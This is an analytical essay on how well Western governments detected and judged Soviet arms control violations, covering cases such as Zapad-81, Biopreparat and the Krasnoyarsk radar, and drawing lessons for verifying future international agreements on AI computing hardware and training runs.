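### Venting, Backfire bombers and Zapad-81

Of the charges still undecided, the venting charge is the most likely to be right. The Limited Test Ban Treaty sets no minimum for the debris that crosses a border, so even a trace is a violation. The 1965 Soviet test that blew open a crater shows that Soviet engineers were sometimes willing to release debris into the open air. After the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, the United States protested twice about venting that it said it could attribute unambiguously to Soviet tests.

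Neither public report of 1987 gives radiation readings, so readers had to trust the government on whether the debris crossed a border. Reagan conceded that it posed no calculable risk to health and had "no apparent military significance". He was more bothered that Soviet officials would not discuss the problem seriously.

The Backfire was a medium bomber that SALT II did not count as a strategic weapon. In return, the Soviet Union promised to build no more than 30 a year and not to extend the plane's range enough to strike the United States. By 1987 the administration had concluded that production had been "slightly more" than 30 a year until 1984. A senator's list in the Congressional Record put it at 32 to 36. At the lower figure, the breach was two aircraft a year, and an outside estimate of factory output could easily be off by that much.

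The objection to Arctic bases was harder to sustain. Soviet air force Backfires made temporary deployments to them from 1983, but Soviet naval Backfires had used the same bases since 1975, four years before the promise. The finding also depended on an American estimate of the plane's range. FAS's *Soviet Military Power*, a copy of the Pentagon's 1986 survey of Soviet forces, lists the Backfire as "intercontinental-capable". If that was right, moving the planes north did not give them a new capability. The charge made more sense if the Pentagon was wrong and had overstated the threat.

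The Helsinki charge concerned Zapad-81, a large Warsaw Pact exercise in September 1981, when Poland was under heavy Soviet pressure. American descriptions of the offense changed. The January 1984 report called Soviet notice of the exercise "inadequate". In a December 1985 directive, Reagan wrote that the Soviet Union had given no prior notification. By March 1987 he was saying it had notified the other signatories but left out required information, including the exercise's name and the number of troops.

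The narrower version is probably correct, because any government that received the notice could see what was missing from it. The omission mattered because Poland's neighbors most needed to know the size of the force. Reagan acknowledged in the same report that since 1981 the Soviet Union had announced every exercise large enough to require notice, though with as little detail as possible. A stricter European agreement took effect in January 1987. By the end of that year Moscow had accepted two inspections under it, and Washington dropped the Helsinki charge from its reports.

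### Violations that Washington never charged

Two important things are missing from the American charges:

- Most of the biological weapons program, including Biopreparat. The reports correctly accused the Soviet Union of having a program, but American analysts knew about only a small part of it.
- The 72 SS-23 missiles in Eastern Europe, where the probable violation was the failure to destroy re-entry vehicles. The INF Treaty took effect only in 1988, so no report in the table could have included them.

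In December 1987 Reagan welcomed a Soviet list of lawful biological facilities as "an unprecedented public declaration". The list was unprecedented, but the Soviet government was hiding dozens of unlawful facilities.

The Soviet Union also committed at least six smaller violations of the INF Treaty. Hafemeister takes his list of them from the official review of 1993, and Washington reported them itself. The Soviet Union moved missiles on their launchers nearly 200 times, although the treaty required it to move them separately. It had notified the Americans of these movements, which suggests that it was not trying to cheat. For ten days in March 1990, it also refused to let Americans X-ray missiles leaving the Votkinsk factory. The two sides agreed on new procedures in both cases.

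### Accuracy and coverage

One measure of this record is accuracy, the share of charges that later evidence bore out, leaving aside those still undecided. Of the seven decided charges, three were right and one was partly right. Counting the partly right charge as half, accuracy was 50 percent.

Coverage is the share of known Soviet violations that Washington had charged. Five violations are reasonably well established: the biological program, the Krasnoyarsk radar, the SS-25, the incomplete notice of Zapad-81, and a narrow violation involving the SS-23s. Washington had charged all but the last, so coverage was 80 percent. Zapad-81 counts in full here because the incomplete notice was itself a breach.

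Both figures change a lot with the method of counting.

| How the cases are counted | Accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 3.5 of 7 (50%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| All undecided charges were wrong | 3.5 of 18 (19%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| All undecided charges were right | 14.5 of 18 (81%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Biological program split into development, production and stockpiling | 5.5 of 9 (61%) | 6 of 7 (86%) |
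| Toxin charge split by country | 3.5 of 9 (39%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Biological program split into its four branches, with only the military one charged | 3.5 of 7 (50%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Legal duties only | 2 of 5 (40%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| Political commitments only | 1.5 of 2 (75%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |

The undecided charges affect accuracy most, since it could be anywhere from 19 to 81 percent depending on how they are resolved. Splitting charges can also put it anywhere from 39 to 61 percent. An official who wanted the reports to look good could raise it by counting each banned biological activity separately, and a critic could lower it by counting each country in the toxin charge separately. With so few cases, one disputed verdict also makes a large difference. If Lee was right about missile defense, accuracy rises to 64 percent.

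Charges about political commitments score better than charges about legal duties, but the difference is less informative than it looks because only two of the political cases have been decided. The table also counts the SALT II charges as political, although some of the encryption took place while the duty was still legally binding.

Coverage is probably too high under any way of counting, because the total leaves out violations that nobody has discovered. The Russian military's biological files are still closed and may contain some of these. The row that splits the biological program into branches best illustrates the problem.

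### Whether stronger grades were more reliable

In a useful grading system, charges made with more confidence should be right more often. The American charges met that test, judged by the last grade each one received. Five of the charges graded as plain "violations" have a verdict, and together they score 3.5 out of 5, or 70 percent. Only two charges with weaker grades have been decided, nuclear testing and nationwide defense, and both were wrong.

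This result depends on the upgrades that the Krasnoyarsk and SS-25 charges received in 1985, after another year of construction and missile tests. If each charge is judged by its first grade, plain violations scored 1.5 out of 3 and weaker findings scored 2 out of 4. Both rates are 50 percent, so Congress could not have used the initial grades to tell which charges to believe. Seven charges is a very small sample, but it doesn't support treating a plain "violation" in a first report as nearly certain.

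The yellow rain charge was the worst failure. The 1984 report, at the Reagan Library, combined the toxin charge and the biological program in a single finding and gave both the same unqualified grade. It was right about the biological program but probably wrong about the toxins. The administration confirmed no attacks from 1984 through 1987. In March 1987 Reagan reported that several new studies had produced no positive results and that "therefore" there was no basis for changing the earlier finding. He applied what he called "strict standards of evidence" only to the new reports. Failing to find new attacks does not disprove old ones, but it should have prompted another look at the original samples, particularly since other laboratories had failed to find toxins in them.

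The nuclear testing charge fared a little better. In a February 1987 directive published by the State Department, Reagan kept the word "likely" but ordered new studies of how to estimate yields, with preliminary results due by April. Bush withdrew the charge in 1990, according to Hafemeister. The government could therefore lower its confidence in a charge as well as raise it, though in this case that took six years and an explosion that American scientists measured at the test site.

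### Rival assessments of the record

Critics in the 1980s had no access to Soviet files, so they concentrated on the fairness and logic of the administration's reports. *Analysis of the Administration's Report on Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Bunn and Rubin, 1987), published in *Arms Control Today*, examined the official case. A December 1986 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record*, suggested that the Soviet Union had largely kept to SALT II. Even an American official called the December 1985 report a "political document" that lacked balance, according to an article in Papers Past.

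The claim about SALT II is plausible if "largely" means most of the treaty's provisions. But the SS-25 broke one of the treaty's central limits, and critics who treated the charges as mostly propaganda were wrong about that missile and the biological program.

The General Advisory Committee erred in the other direction, with a much longer list than the administration's. TIME reported that the Arms Control Association dismissed it as "largely stale claims". A longer list can improve coverage only if the added charges include violations that others had missed, and more suspicion could not have put Biopreparat on the list before Pasechnik defected. More aggressive accusers also tended to add detail that the evidence could not support. In his list in the Congressional Record, for example, the senator claimed that 100 to 200 SS-16s were hidden at Plesetsk, where the administration claimed only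 a probable violation.

Ford wrote his 2020 retrospective as a serving official who wanted a new treaty with Russia and China and was warning negotiators about Moscow's record. He argues that Soviet and Russian compliance got worse when relations with Washington were hostile and improved when they relaxed. This fits the 1989 admission about Krasnoyarsk but not the origins of the worst violations. The Soviet Union expanded its biological program in the early 1970s, when relations were improving, and approved the Krasnoyarsk radar three months after signing SALT II. Ford also reports that Russia kept to New START's limits while it was violating the INF Treaty, so hostility cannot be the whole explanation. His main source is the American compliance reports, which he cannot use to test their own charges, and he quotes the 1984 toxin finding without comment.

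The official review of 1993 had a similar weakness. Clinton (1993) explained in *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting a Report on Soviet Treaty Compliance* that its judgments came from earlier reports to Congress. The Senate had asked the president to go further and compare the military importance of Soviet violations with that of Soviet compliance. Hafemeister, who had worked on the request as a Senate staff member, was scathing about the result. On the INF Treaty, the review gave violations about twenty times as much space as compliance. It also left out that the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles able to carry 3,154 warheads, compared with 856 warheads on the American side.

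Hafemeister is right that a simple count is misleading. The table counts a missing troop number and a continental missile defense as one charge each, though they are not equally dangerous. He judged that the Krasnoyarsk radar would have had no military significance in shooting down American missiles, and that the six INF violations were mostly sloppiness. In 1985 Reagan had argued that all deliberate violations were "equally important" in one sense, because each cast doubt on Soviet commitment to arms control. His argument is a reason to report small violations, but it does not show that they were a military threat.

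But the Senate's request covered only nuclear and missile-defense treaties, so Hafemeister's comparison leaves out the biological program. Including it makes the Soviet record considerably worse, because the program employed tens of thousands of people and had weapons meant for cities. It also makes the American record harder to grade, because Washington made this charge, the most important one, correctly in 1984 but had little idea of how important it was.

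## Why Western assumptions about verification failed

Several of the errors in the American record began with assumptions that seemed sensible at the time. These assumptions concerned what the Soviet Union would want to build, what Western intelligence would notice, and how governments would respond.

### Judging a weapon by its value to oneself

In February 1969, a CIA estimate of Soviet biological weapons said that recent evidence "points to the development of BW weapons". The CIA prepared the estimate, which Air University's *Nixon Administration (1969-1972)* reproduces, with the intelligence arms of the State and Defense Departments and the National Security Agency. The analysts could find no satisfactory innocent explanation for Soviet work on turning botulinum toxin into an aerosol. They doubted that the Soviet Union would use such weapons first, or find them effective on a battlefield,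 because the effects were slow and unpredictable.

The assumption that a rival would share the American view is clearer in the minutes of a National Security Council meeting that November, a week before Nixon renounced biological weapons. Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, had prepared to say that American knowledge of Soviet capabilities and intentions was "very limited". The council spent most of its time on how useful the weapons were to the United States. Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, thought retaliation might take a month, including two weeks for the disease to incubate. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird said biological weapons were not a deterrent. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made almost the only remark about the Soviet program: "We don't know what the Soviets have, but they are interested."

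American officials had good reason to expect Soviet interest in biological weapons, because the United States had been developing them since the Second World War. Leitenberg found that nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed one already discernible in the American program. Carus (2014), in his *Book Review* of the history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, notes that the Soviet bomblet was apparently based on a US Army design from the late 1950s. Soviet planners copied American weapons but paid less attention to later American decisions about them. The February estimate mentioned evidence that Soviet commanders might receive biological weapons if their armies were retreating, a use that does not appear in the November minutes.

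A low opinion of the weapons also made it easier to accept a convention without inspection, since a cheater would gain only weapons the United States had just decided to discard. Inspection faced practical obstacles too. Philip Farley, the deputy director of the arms control agency, told the council that an inspection scheme would be difficult to devise, although he wanted to look at one. Leitenberg adds that Moscow would not consider on-site verification before 1986. Kissinger's complaint at the meeting about "another unverifiable arms control agreement" referred to the Geneva Protocol, not the convention.

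The decision to accept the convention without inspection is easier to defend than its results suggest. The United States was giving up its biological weapons anyway, so it conceded very little by joining, and insisting on inspection would probably have prevented any convention. The political scientist Jane Vaynman and her co-author argue that arms control is rare because monitoring has to reveal enough to show compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the state being watched. Without the convention, the Soviet program would have been legal, and the British and American ambassadors would have had no violation to protest in 1990.

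Western governments then made a worse mistake by cutting back their work on biological weapons intelligence, even though a treaty requires more intelligence when it has no inspections.

### Seeing a significant violation in time

Under the "adequate" standard of verification, the United States expected to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. The standard worked well for the Krasnoyarsk radar, because American analysts found the building years before it could have operated.

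Western assumptions about verification failed for biological weapons, where more than 14 years passed between the convention's entry into force and Pasechnik's defection. A new missile has to be flight-tested before anyone can rely on it, and a large radar has to stand in the open, but biological weapons facilities have, in Smithson's words, "scant exterior visual signatures". Most of the Soviet work took place inside buildings that could equally have made vaccines.

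American analysts had seen part of this problem early. In a 1963 estimate that Leitenberg quotes, they reported no mass production facility and no evidence of a stockpile, but pointed out that research laboratories and existing vaccine plants "could provide these agents in quantity". The Soviet Union later built standby plants similar to what they described. The analysts had no way to tell whether the Soviet government was pursuing this possibility.

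A country that discovers a half-built radar has years to respond, but the Soviet standby plants could begin producing thousands of tons of agent within a year of a mobilization order. Even a rival that knew about the plants would have had to notice the order to get useful warning of an attack.

One can reasonably argue that nothing militarily significant to the United States got past the standard. The known Soviet delivery systems could not reach the continental United States outside Alaska, and American nuclear forces remained intact. The argument is much weaker for Western Europe, which was within reach. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, observes that when a treaty has many parties, it is harder to say whom a violation threatens, and how seriously. The argument also depends on outsiders knowing what weapons the Soviet Union had. Carus finds it hard to believe that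 so large a program produced only a bomblet and a sprayer, and the records that could settle this are still secret.

### How much to infer from finding nothing

Chayes (2006) writes that verification serves to reassure and to deter. Reassurance is harder to judge because an honest country and a successful cheater can look the same. According to Leitenberg, the arms control community largely thought in the years after 1972 that biological warfare was no longer a problem.

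How far silence should reassure anyone depends on how likely the monitoring was to find a program if one existed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the size of the effect. Suppose an analyst starts by thinking there is a 50 percent chance that a country has a secret program, and suppose the monitoring never raises a false alarm. If *d* is the chance that it would reveal a real program, then after it finds nothing:

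P(program | nothing found) = 0.5(1 − *d*) ÷ [0.5(1 − *d*) + 0.5]

In a group of 200 such countries, 100 with programs and 100 without, monitoring that catches 90 percent of programs would miss 10 programs. Of the 110 countries that appear clean, 10, or about 9 percent, would be cheating. Monitoring that catches only 20 percent would miss 80 programs, so 180 countries would appear clean and 80 of them, about 44 percent, would be cheating. In the second case, finding no program in a country lowers the analyst's estimate that it has one only slightly, from 50 percent to about 44 percent.

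Years of silence did little to make up for weak monitoring, because the chances of discovery were not independent from year to year. If each year had brought an independent 20 percent chance of discovery, a violation would have had only about a 10 percent chance of staying hidden for ten years. But a satellite that could not see through the roof of a Biopreparat institute in 1976 could not see through it in 1986 either, so the second decade of photographs added little reassurance. People who understood the program offered a better chance of discovery, but very few of them could leave before 1989.

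The same reasoning limits what an ambiguous sign can prove. Suppose that 60 percent of countries with a weapons program would build a certain type of secure laboratory, but so would 40 percent of countries without one. If analysts thought a country was 50 percent likely to have a program, finding the laboratory would raise that probability only to 60 percent. Officials who treated dual-use activity as proof made a similar error to those who were reassured by a lack of evidence, because neither group asked what they would expect to see if they were wrong.

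Finding no violation is still good evidence of compliance where monitoring is strong. A nationwide missile defense would have needed interceptors, launchers and radars across the Soviet Union, and satellites had a good chance of seeing them, so American analysts could reasonably take some comfort from not finding a completed system. Dismissing such evidence altogether can also lead to mistakes. Inspectors searching Iraq before the 2003 invasion found no biological weapons, and Iraq had none. But in 1980 nobody could say whether analysts' chance of detecting a Soviet biological program was closer to 90 percent or to 20.

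### One strategic plan or several separate decisions

Many American critics treated Soviet violations as parts of a single policy. Senator Malcolm Wallop, a Wyoming Republican, wrote in 1983 that dictatorships used arms control to increase their capacity for war against democracies. The national security adviser, William Clark, recommended Wallop's article to Reagan as "tough" and "thought-provoking" in a covering memo; both are in the Reagan Library's *Soviet Arms Control Compliance and US Policy* (1983). The administration reasoned similarly when it found that a collection of Soviet missile-defense activities might mean preparation for a nationwide system.

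The radar, the biological program and the SS-23 transfers had different origins. The military put the radar inland mainly to save money, while the biological program expanded after well-connected scientists used it to seek funds for their field. These two decisions were about eight years apart, and nothing in the available record connects them. The SS-23 transfers came from arrangements with allied armies that predated the INF Treaty.

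The critics' view has some merit. The same political system produced all three cases. It let the military keep secrets from diplomats, gave nobody outside the program the power to object, and made exposure at home unlikely. These conditions could produce many violations without anyone planning them together. Wallop also pointed to evidence of how Soviet officers thought about nuclear war, including exercises in the summer of 1980 in which they practiced reloading missile silos, a procedure that took a few days. This evidence was informative about Soviet strategy, but it did not show that the strategy explained every breach. The closed files could still contain a common plan for the biological weapons, since very little is known about how the military meant to use them.

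If the violations were all part of one plan, proof of one was evidence for the others, but if the decisions were separate, each charge needed its own evidence. The remedies differed too, because an agreement with the top leadership could end one violation and leave another running. Once Gorbachev decided to give up the radar, the Soviet Union took it down. Yeltsin banned the biological work by decree in April 1992, but according to Leitenberg, American officials said two years later that his decrees "have not filtered down to the working levels".

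### Iklé's question about what follows detection

Most debate about verification concerned how to catch a violator, but the strategist Fred Iklé argued that the risk of detection would not deter a government unless it expected the consequences to outweigh its gains. He made this argument in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), written for the RAND Corporation, and developed it in his January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* essay "After Detection—What?" He later headed the US arms control agency.

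In the essay, which Roberts quotes and summarizes, Iklé wrote that a violator might believe it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". He expected world opinion to be a weak punishment because people forget quickly. He also thought that an injured government might hesitate to punish a past violation if doing so would endanger other policies that seemed more promising.

Iklé distinguished two military responses to a violation. "Restorative" measures return the balance to where it would have been without the treaty. "Punitive" measures leave the violator worse off than if it had complied. He thought restorative measures alone were a poor deterrent, and described the cheater's attitude as "heads you lose, tails we're even".

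An uncertain response can undo most of the benefit of good monitoring. Suppose cheating is worth a gain *G* if it goes unpunished, and the injured country can cancel that gain by restoring the military balance. With a 90 percent chance of being caught, the cheater still expects to gain 0.1*G*. To make cheating unprofitable, the injured country must also impose a loss *L* large enough that 0.9*L* exceeds 0.1*G*, so the loss has to be more than about 11 percent of the gain. Now suppose the injured country never restores the balance and punishes only one in four detected violations. The cheater always keeps the gain, and the chance of punishment falls to 22.5 percent, so the loss has to be more than about 4.4 times the gain.

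The biological program is the clearest Soviet example of Iklé's problem. After October 1989 the British and American governments had Pasechnik's detailed account, but more than a year of private protests failed to close the program. In 1990 and 1991 they were also negotiating German unification, the treaty on conventional forces in Europe and START, which Bush and Gorbachev signed at the end of July 1991. A public accusation could have endangered those talks and weakened Gorbachev at home. It could also have exposed Pasechnik, and possibly other sources. The two governments probably considered avoiding these risks more important than forcing an early end to the program.

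A restorative response was hardly available. Roberts points out that the United States was not going to rebuild the biological arsenal it had abandoned in response to Russian violations. General Wheeler had told the council in 1969 that the plant at Pine Bluff could begin production within 30 days, but would take two to three years to reopen if it were closed. Defensive measures such as vaccines and protective equipment were possible, but they would not have punished the violator.

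The quiet approach still had results. It led to the visits of January 1991, and the other negotiations removed large numbers of weapons whose existence nobody disputed. It is easier to defend in the spring of 1990, when Gorbachev might still have investigated and acted, than in the summer of 1991, when Moscow had given false answers for more than a year and could by then tolerate private protests.

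Pressure on Russia increased after the Soviet collapse. Leitenberg reports that Congress barred money for dismantling Russian strategic weapons unless the president could certify that Russia was committed to complying with its arms control agreements. He credits this law and continued British and American pressure with halting all or part of the program. The pressure had a limited effect, since two more defectors brought worrying news in late 1992 and in 1993. In May 1995 Russia agreed in principle to visits to its military biological sites that August, but a year later they had not taken place.

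Roberts concluded in 2001 that governments had rarely restored compliance except after a change of regime, as in Russia. The Krasnoyarsk radar is an important exception, because the Soviet government itself admitted the violation and began the dismantling. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* uses it as one of four historical cases. Washington could insist that the radar be dismantled before any strategic arms treaty because the radar was visible and revealing how the Americans knew about it would not endanger anyone's life. Biopreparat was hidden, and revealing how the Americans knew about it would have put a life at risk.

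Even without such obstacles, governments tend to neglect agreements after signing them. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* describes a general hope that nothing will go wrong and that, if something does, somebody else will deal with it. Wallop, applying Iklé's argument to democracies, added that politicians who have staked their reputations on a treaty have reason to avoid declaring it broken. A leader who does declare a violation must also propose a response, which may be expensive.

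### Politics on both sides

Those incentives affected how people read the evidence. Officials who distrusted Soviet intentions tended to overstate weak cases, and some supporters of arms control explained away strong ones.

Wallop's article shows both habits, partly by accident. He reported a dispute between two fellow senators, James McClure and Joseph Biden, over the missile later known as the SS-25. Biden argued that under SALT II, the missile's differences from older ones could not count as a violation until its twelfth test, and there had been only three. Wallop conceded that Biden was technically right but said McClure had the substantive case, because further tests would not change the missile's dimensions. The START data later supported McClure. Yet Wallop also exaggerated, claiming that the missile's throw-weight differed by more than 200 percent from that of any comparable Soviet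 missile. The eventual figures showed an increase of 67 percent over the SS-13, still far above the five percent limit.

On nuclear tests, Wallop misjudged both the size of an effect and the scientific case for correcting for it. He wrote that geophysicists had lobbied for a new formula because the old one kept producing evidence against the Soviet Union, and that there was little reason to prefer either formula. The hot rock under Nevada was a good physical reason to prefer the new one, and the on-site measurement in 1988 supported the larger correction. By presenting the correction as politically motivated, he gave readers a reason to ignore it.

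Biden was less partisan than his argument about the twelfth test suggests. He had conceded that the Soviet Union was violating the BWC, though he still supported SALT II. A government can break one treaty and find another worth keeping, so Wallop was wrong to call these positions contradictory. A better example of excessive charity is the claim by congressmen who visited the unfinished Krasnoyarsk radar in 1987 that it did not yet violate the ABM Treaty. Roberts describes the extremes of this debate as people who thought totalitarian states would inevitably cheat and people who assumed that anyone who alleged a violation was trying to destroy arms control.

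The yellow rain allegation did the most damage to American credibility. The Defense Intelligence Agency's public booklet *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* mentioned the offensive biological program and the supply of toxins to Southeast Asia in the same sentence, and presented both as violations of the convention. Readers who lost confidence in the toxin evidence therefore had a reason to doubt the correct charge about the biological program. According to Roberts, many American allies concluded that Washington could not be trusted to get its evidence right. He adds that allies sometimes find it convenient to dispute evidence because accepting it would oblige them to act.

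### Collection, analysis and policy

Intelligence agencies do not deserve all the blame for this. In *Living Weapons* (2009), Koblentz argues that Western intelligence on the Soviet biological weapons program was better than people commonly think. He attributes the difficulty to deception, the overlap between offensive, defensive and civilian work, and the lack of easily detected signs.

The declassified estimates give him considerable support. *The Probability of Soviet Employment of BW and CW*, an American estimate covering 1951 to 1954, already judged it "highly probable" that the Soviet Union had an extensive program to develop biological agents and equipment. Analysts in 1969 saw signs of weapons development, and by 1984 the American government was publicly accusing the Soviet Union of a violation. All of these judgments were right about the program's existence.

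They were much weaker on detail. Leitenberg notes that a 1954 estimate showed no knowledge of any specific Soviet program, which makes the confidence of the earlier estimate look partly like guesswork. Thirty years later, American analysts still did not know what Biopreparat was for. Koblentz's defense therefore holds for the existence of a program, but not for its size or organization. Those gaps mattered because officials could not ask to inspect institutes they did not suspect, and Moscow could easily deny a vague charge.

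The failures were in collection (obtaining information), analysis (interpreting it), and policy (deciding what to do). Separating them makes it clearer which ones better intelligence could have prevented.

| Case | Main kind of failure | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat before October 1989 | Collection | Western services had no senior source inside, and satellites could not show the purpose of the buildings |
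| SS-23s in Eastern Europe | Collection and policy | Satellites missed the missiles, and American negotiators did not ask about transfers to allies |
| Nuclear test yields | Analysis | Officials used too small a correction for the geology of the Soviet site |
| Yellow rain | Analysis and policy | Investigators lacked good controls, and officials announced the result before a second laboratory had confirmed it |
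| Biological intelligence after 1972 | Policy | Governments accepted a treaty without inspection and then reduced the effort to watch for violations |
| Biological program, 1989 to 1991 | Policy | Two governments had good information but did not apply enough pressure to stop the work |

The categories overlap, since a government that closes an intelligence desk will later collect less. But the failure in the last row is hard to blame on collection or analysis, because by then both governments had Pasechnik's account and understood its importance.

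## What the Soviet record implies for agreements on AI

American analysts spotted the illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk because the ABM Treaty limited where a very large building could stand. Compliance with the BWC depended on the purpose of work inside ordinary-looking laboratories, and the treaty's worst violation stayed hidden for more than 14 years. An international agreement on artificial intelligence could contain both kinds of rule.

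### What an agreement could limit

An AI agreement might limit computing hardware, large training runs, the uses of finished models, or AI research that AI systems do themselves.

Hardware is the easiest of these to observe. Developers train the most capable models on thousands of specialized chips in large data centers. Satellites can photograph the construction of these buildings, so a rule on their size or location could be checked much like the rule on radars. A limit on the number of chips would be harder to check because chips are easy to move. It would depend on declarations, and a government could leave chips out as the Soviet Union left out its SS-23s. In November 2026 the US government was investigating an executive for possible chip smuggling, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese buyers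 were ordering few of the American chips they could still get because China was building its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. American sales records would not include those Chinese chips.

A limit on training runs would resemble the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, because outsiders would probably have to estimate the size of each run. In training, a developer builds a model by repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The size of a run is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations. Suppose a treaty capped training at 3 × 10^25 operations, and inspectors knew that a developer had used 10,000 chips for 100 days. If each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations per second, the maximum total is 8.64 × 10^25. But real chips spend much of their time waiting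 for data. If they worked at 30 percent of capacity, the run used about 2.6 × 10^25 operations, which is under the cap, but at 40 percent it used about 3.5 × 10^25 and broke the treaty.

The assumed percentage would play the same role as the correction for Nevada's hot rock, and governments could argue about it for just as long. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists estimating this percentage among the unsolved research problems. One remedy, suggested by the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, would be for two governments to observe a training run of known size together and use it to calibrate their estimates.

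Limits on how models are used are closer to the BWC, because the equipment is dual-use, as Biopreparat's fermenters were. A model that finds flaws in software can help a company repair them or help an attacker exploit them, and the same chips can run it for either purpose.

Automated AI research may be the hardest to limit. An AI system that writes and tests code for a better model could look much like one doing ordinary software work. It might also need less hardware than a large training run, and its main product would be ideas. A cap on computing power would not stop this kind of progress, because better training data and algorithms would keep improving models (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*).

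The radar rule worked because it depended on a radar's location and direction rather than its purpose. One proposal for AI would similarly limit how much data can flow between groups of chips. Chips training a model constantly exchange large updates to it, while a finished model answering questions needs to receive and send little more than text. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights and an update needs two bytes per weight. Sending the update over a 10-megabyte-per-second link would take about five and a half hours, but the same link could carry more than a million words of text every second. Groups of chips connected this way could serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model together.

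Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider this one of the more promising ways to distinguish permitted from forbidden work. Inspectors would need to see the hardware but not the developer's code. But better methods of training across distant sites could make the two kinds of work harder to tell apart, because the chips would have to exchange less data.

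A rule that is easy to check may also miss the danger it was meant to prevent. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect verification of a training limit would not show whether the limit made anyone safer. SALT II's five-percent rule for new missiles had the same problem because it ignored accuracy.

### Six layers of verification

According to Baker and colleagues, verifying an agreement on AI mainly requires checking that declared uses of AI chips comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. Ruling out undeclared uses means accounting for all the work at known data centers and finding any hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. Inspectors under the INF Treaty did well at checking declared missiles, but nobody found 72 undeclared missiles in Eastern Europe.

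The paper proposes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance by itself. This working paper draws on published research and 18 expert interviews, and had not been formally peer reviewed. The proposal covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months, so it would not cover smaller projects. The last column of the table compares each layer with a failure from the Soviet cases.

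| Layer | What it would observe | What it assumes | How ready it is | Cold War failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Records of what each chip did | Rivals can trust the chip's design and manufacturer | Some features are common, but not yet secure enough against a determined state | Satellites could not show what happened inside Biopreparat's buildings |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Both sides can vet the device and match the data to declared work | Needs research; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware | The same |
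| Analog sensors | Physical signs such as power use | Analysts know how much power a given job should need | Needs research and trusted computers for the analysis | Officials used the wrong correction for Soviet test yields |
| Whistleblower programs | What employees know | Someone knows of a violation and will report it | Could start soon; effectiveness unclear | Soviet scientists had no safe way to report |
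| Interviews | Whether employees' accounts agree | Those involved cannot all lie convincingly | Could start soon; effectiveness unclear | Visitors in 1991 mostly heard prepared answers |
| National intelligence | Human sources, communications and computer networks | Governments keep looking, and others believe what they find | Already exists; effectiveness unclear | Western governments cut biological weapons intelligence after 1972 |

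The three technical layers are all meant to check a developer's declaration against activity in the data center. A tap might show that traffic between chips did not match the declared job. With sensors, inspectors would first repeat some of the declared work on a separate computer to confirm that it produced the claimed result. They would then check whether all the declared jobs together accounted for the power the data center used. Developers might accept these checks because trusted devices could do the analysis without showing the model or its training data to foreign inspectors.

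The paper describes the layers as "largely independent", but the Soviet cases give some reason for doubt. If each of six independent layers had a 50 percent chance of finding a violation, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 98 percent (1 − 0.5^6). But whistleblower programs, interviews and human intelligence all depend on people who know about the violation, so the Soviet practice of telling most employees very little would weaken all three. Taps and sensors can monitor only the chips they are attached to, so an undeclared data center could evade both. If the three technical layers succeeded or failed together, and so did the three based on people, the chance would fall to 75 percent. The real figures are unknown, but assuming that the layers are independent could overstate the chance of discovery.

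The technical layers also need much more work. Baker and colleagues write that a violator could probably get around them until researchers solve a long list of problems, and recommend running pilot projects and having independent experts try to defeat the designs.

Verification could itself cause harm by exposing trade secrets or concentrating power in whoever controls the monitoring. The risk is greatest with devices that can also switch chips off. The paper suggests requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

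### Finding chips and checking what they do

Scher and Thiergart start with specific goals instead of layers. Their first goal is to know where the AI chips are. Inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure no one removes any. This could begin immediately, but the host would have to let the inspectors in.

A new chip, or a second processor beside an existing one, could instead prove its location remotely by answering messages from servers around the world. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives two milliseconds after the message was sent must come from within 300 kilometers of the server. Replies to several servers would narrow the area further. The method works only if the chip can protect the secret key that identifies it, and current chips probably need better protection against tampering.

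Scher and Thiergart would track chips through their supply chain instead of relying on a search for secret data centers. The chain is narrow, so monitors could start at the factories. Of the proposals, this one best addresses the SS-23 problem, because inspectors could compare the declaration with production records and detect chips that had disappeared before the first count. Chips that companies had already sold would be harder to trace.

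The second goal is to show that known chips are not doing a forbidden training run. A data center would keep a register of its work, and inspectors would check how much of it they could confirm. Suppose 10,000 chips run for 90 days, a total of 21.6 million chip-hours. If inspectors can confirm 95 percent of that time, about 1.1 million chip-hours remain, too few for a forbidden run that needed 5 million. But five similar data centers would have about 5.4 million unconfirmed chip-hours, so inspectors would have to add up the unconfirmed time across sites. They would also have to lower the 5 million figure whenever better algorithms reduced the computing needed for the same result.

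To confirm the register, inspectors could rerun part of the declared work in a data center that both sides trusted. Scher and Thiergart call the requirement for a trusted data center "a tall order". Alternatively, a tamper-resistant processor beside each AI chip could take snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared job. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version of this processor in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

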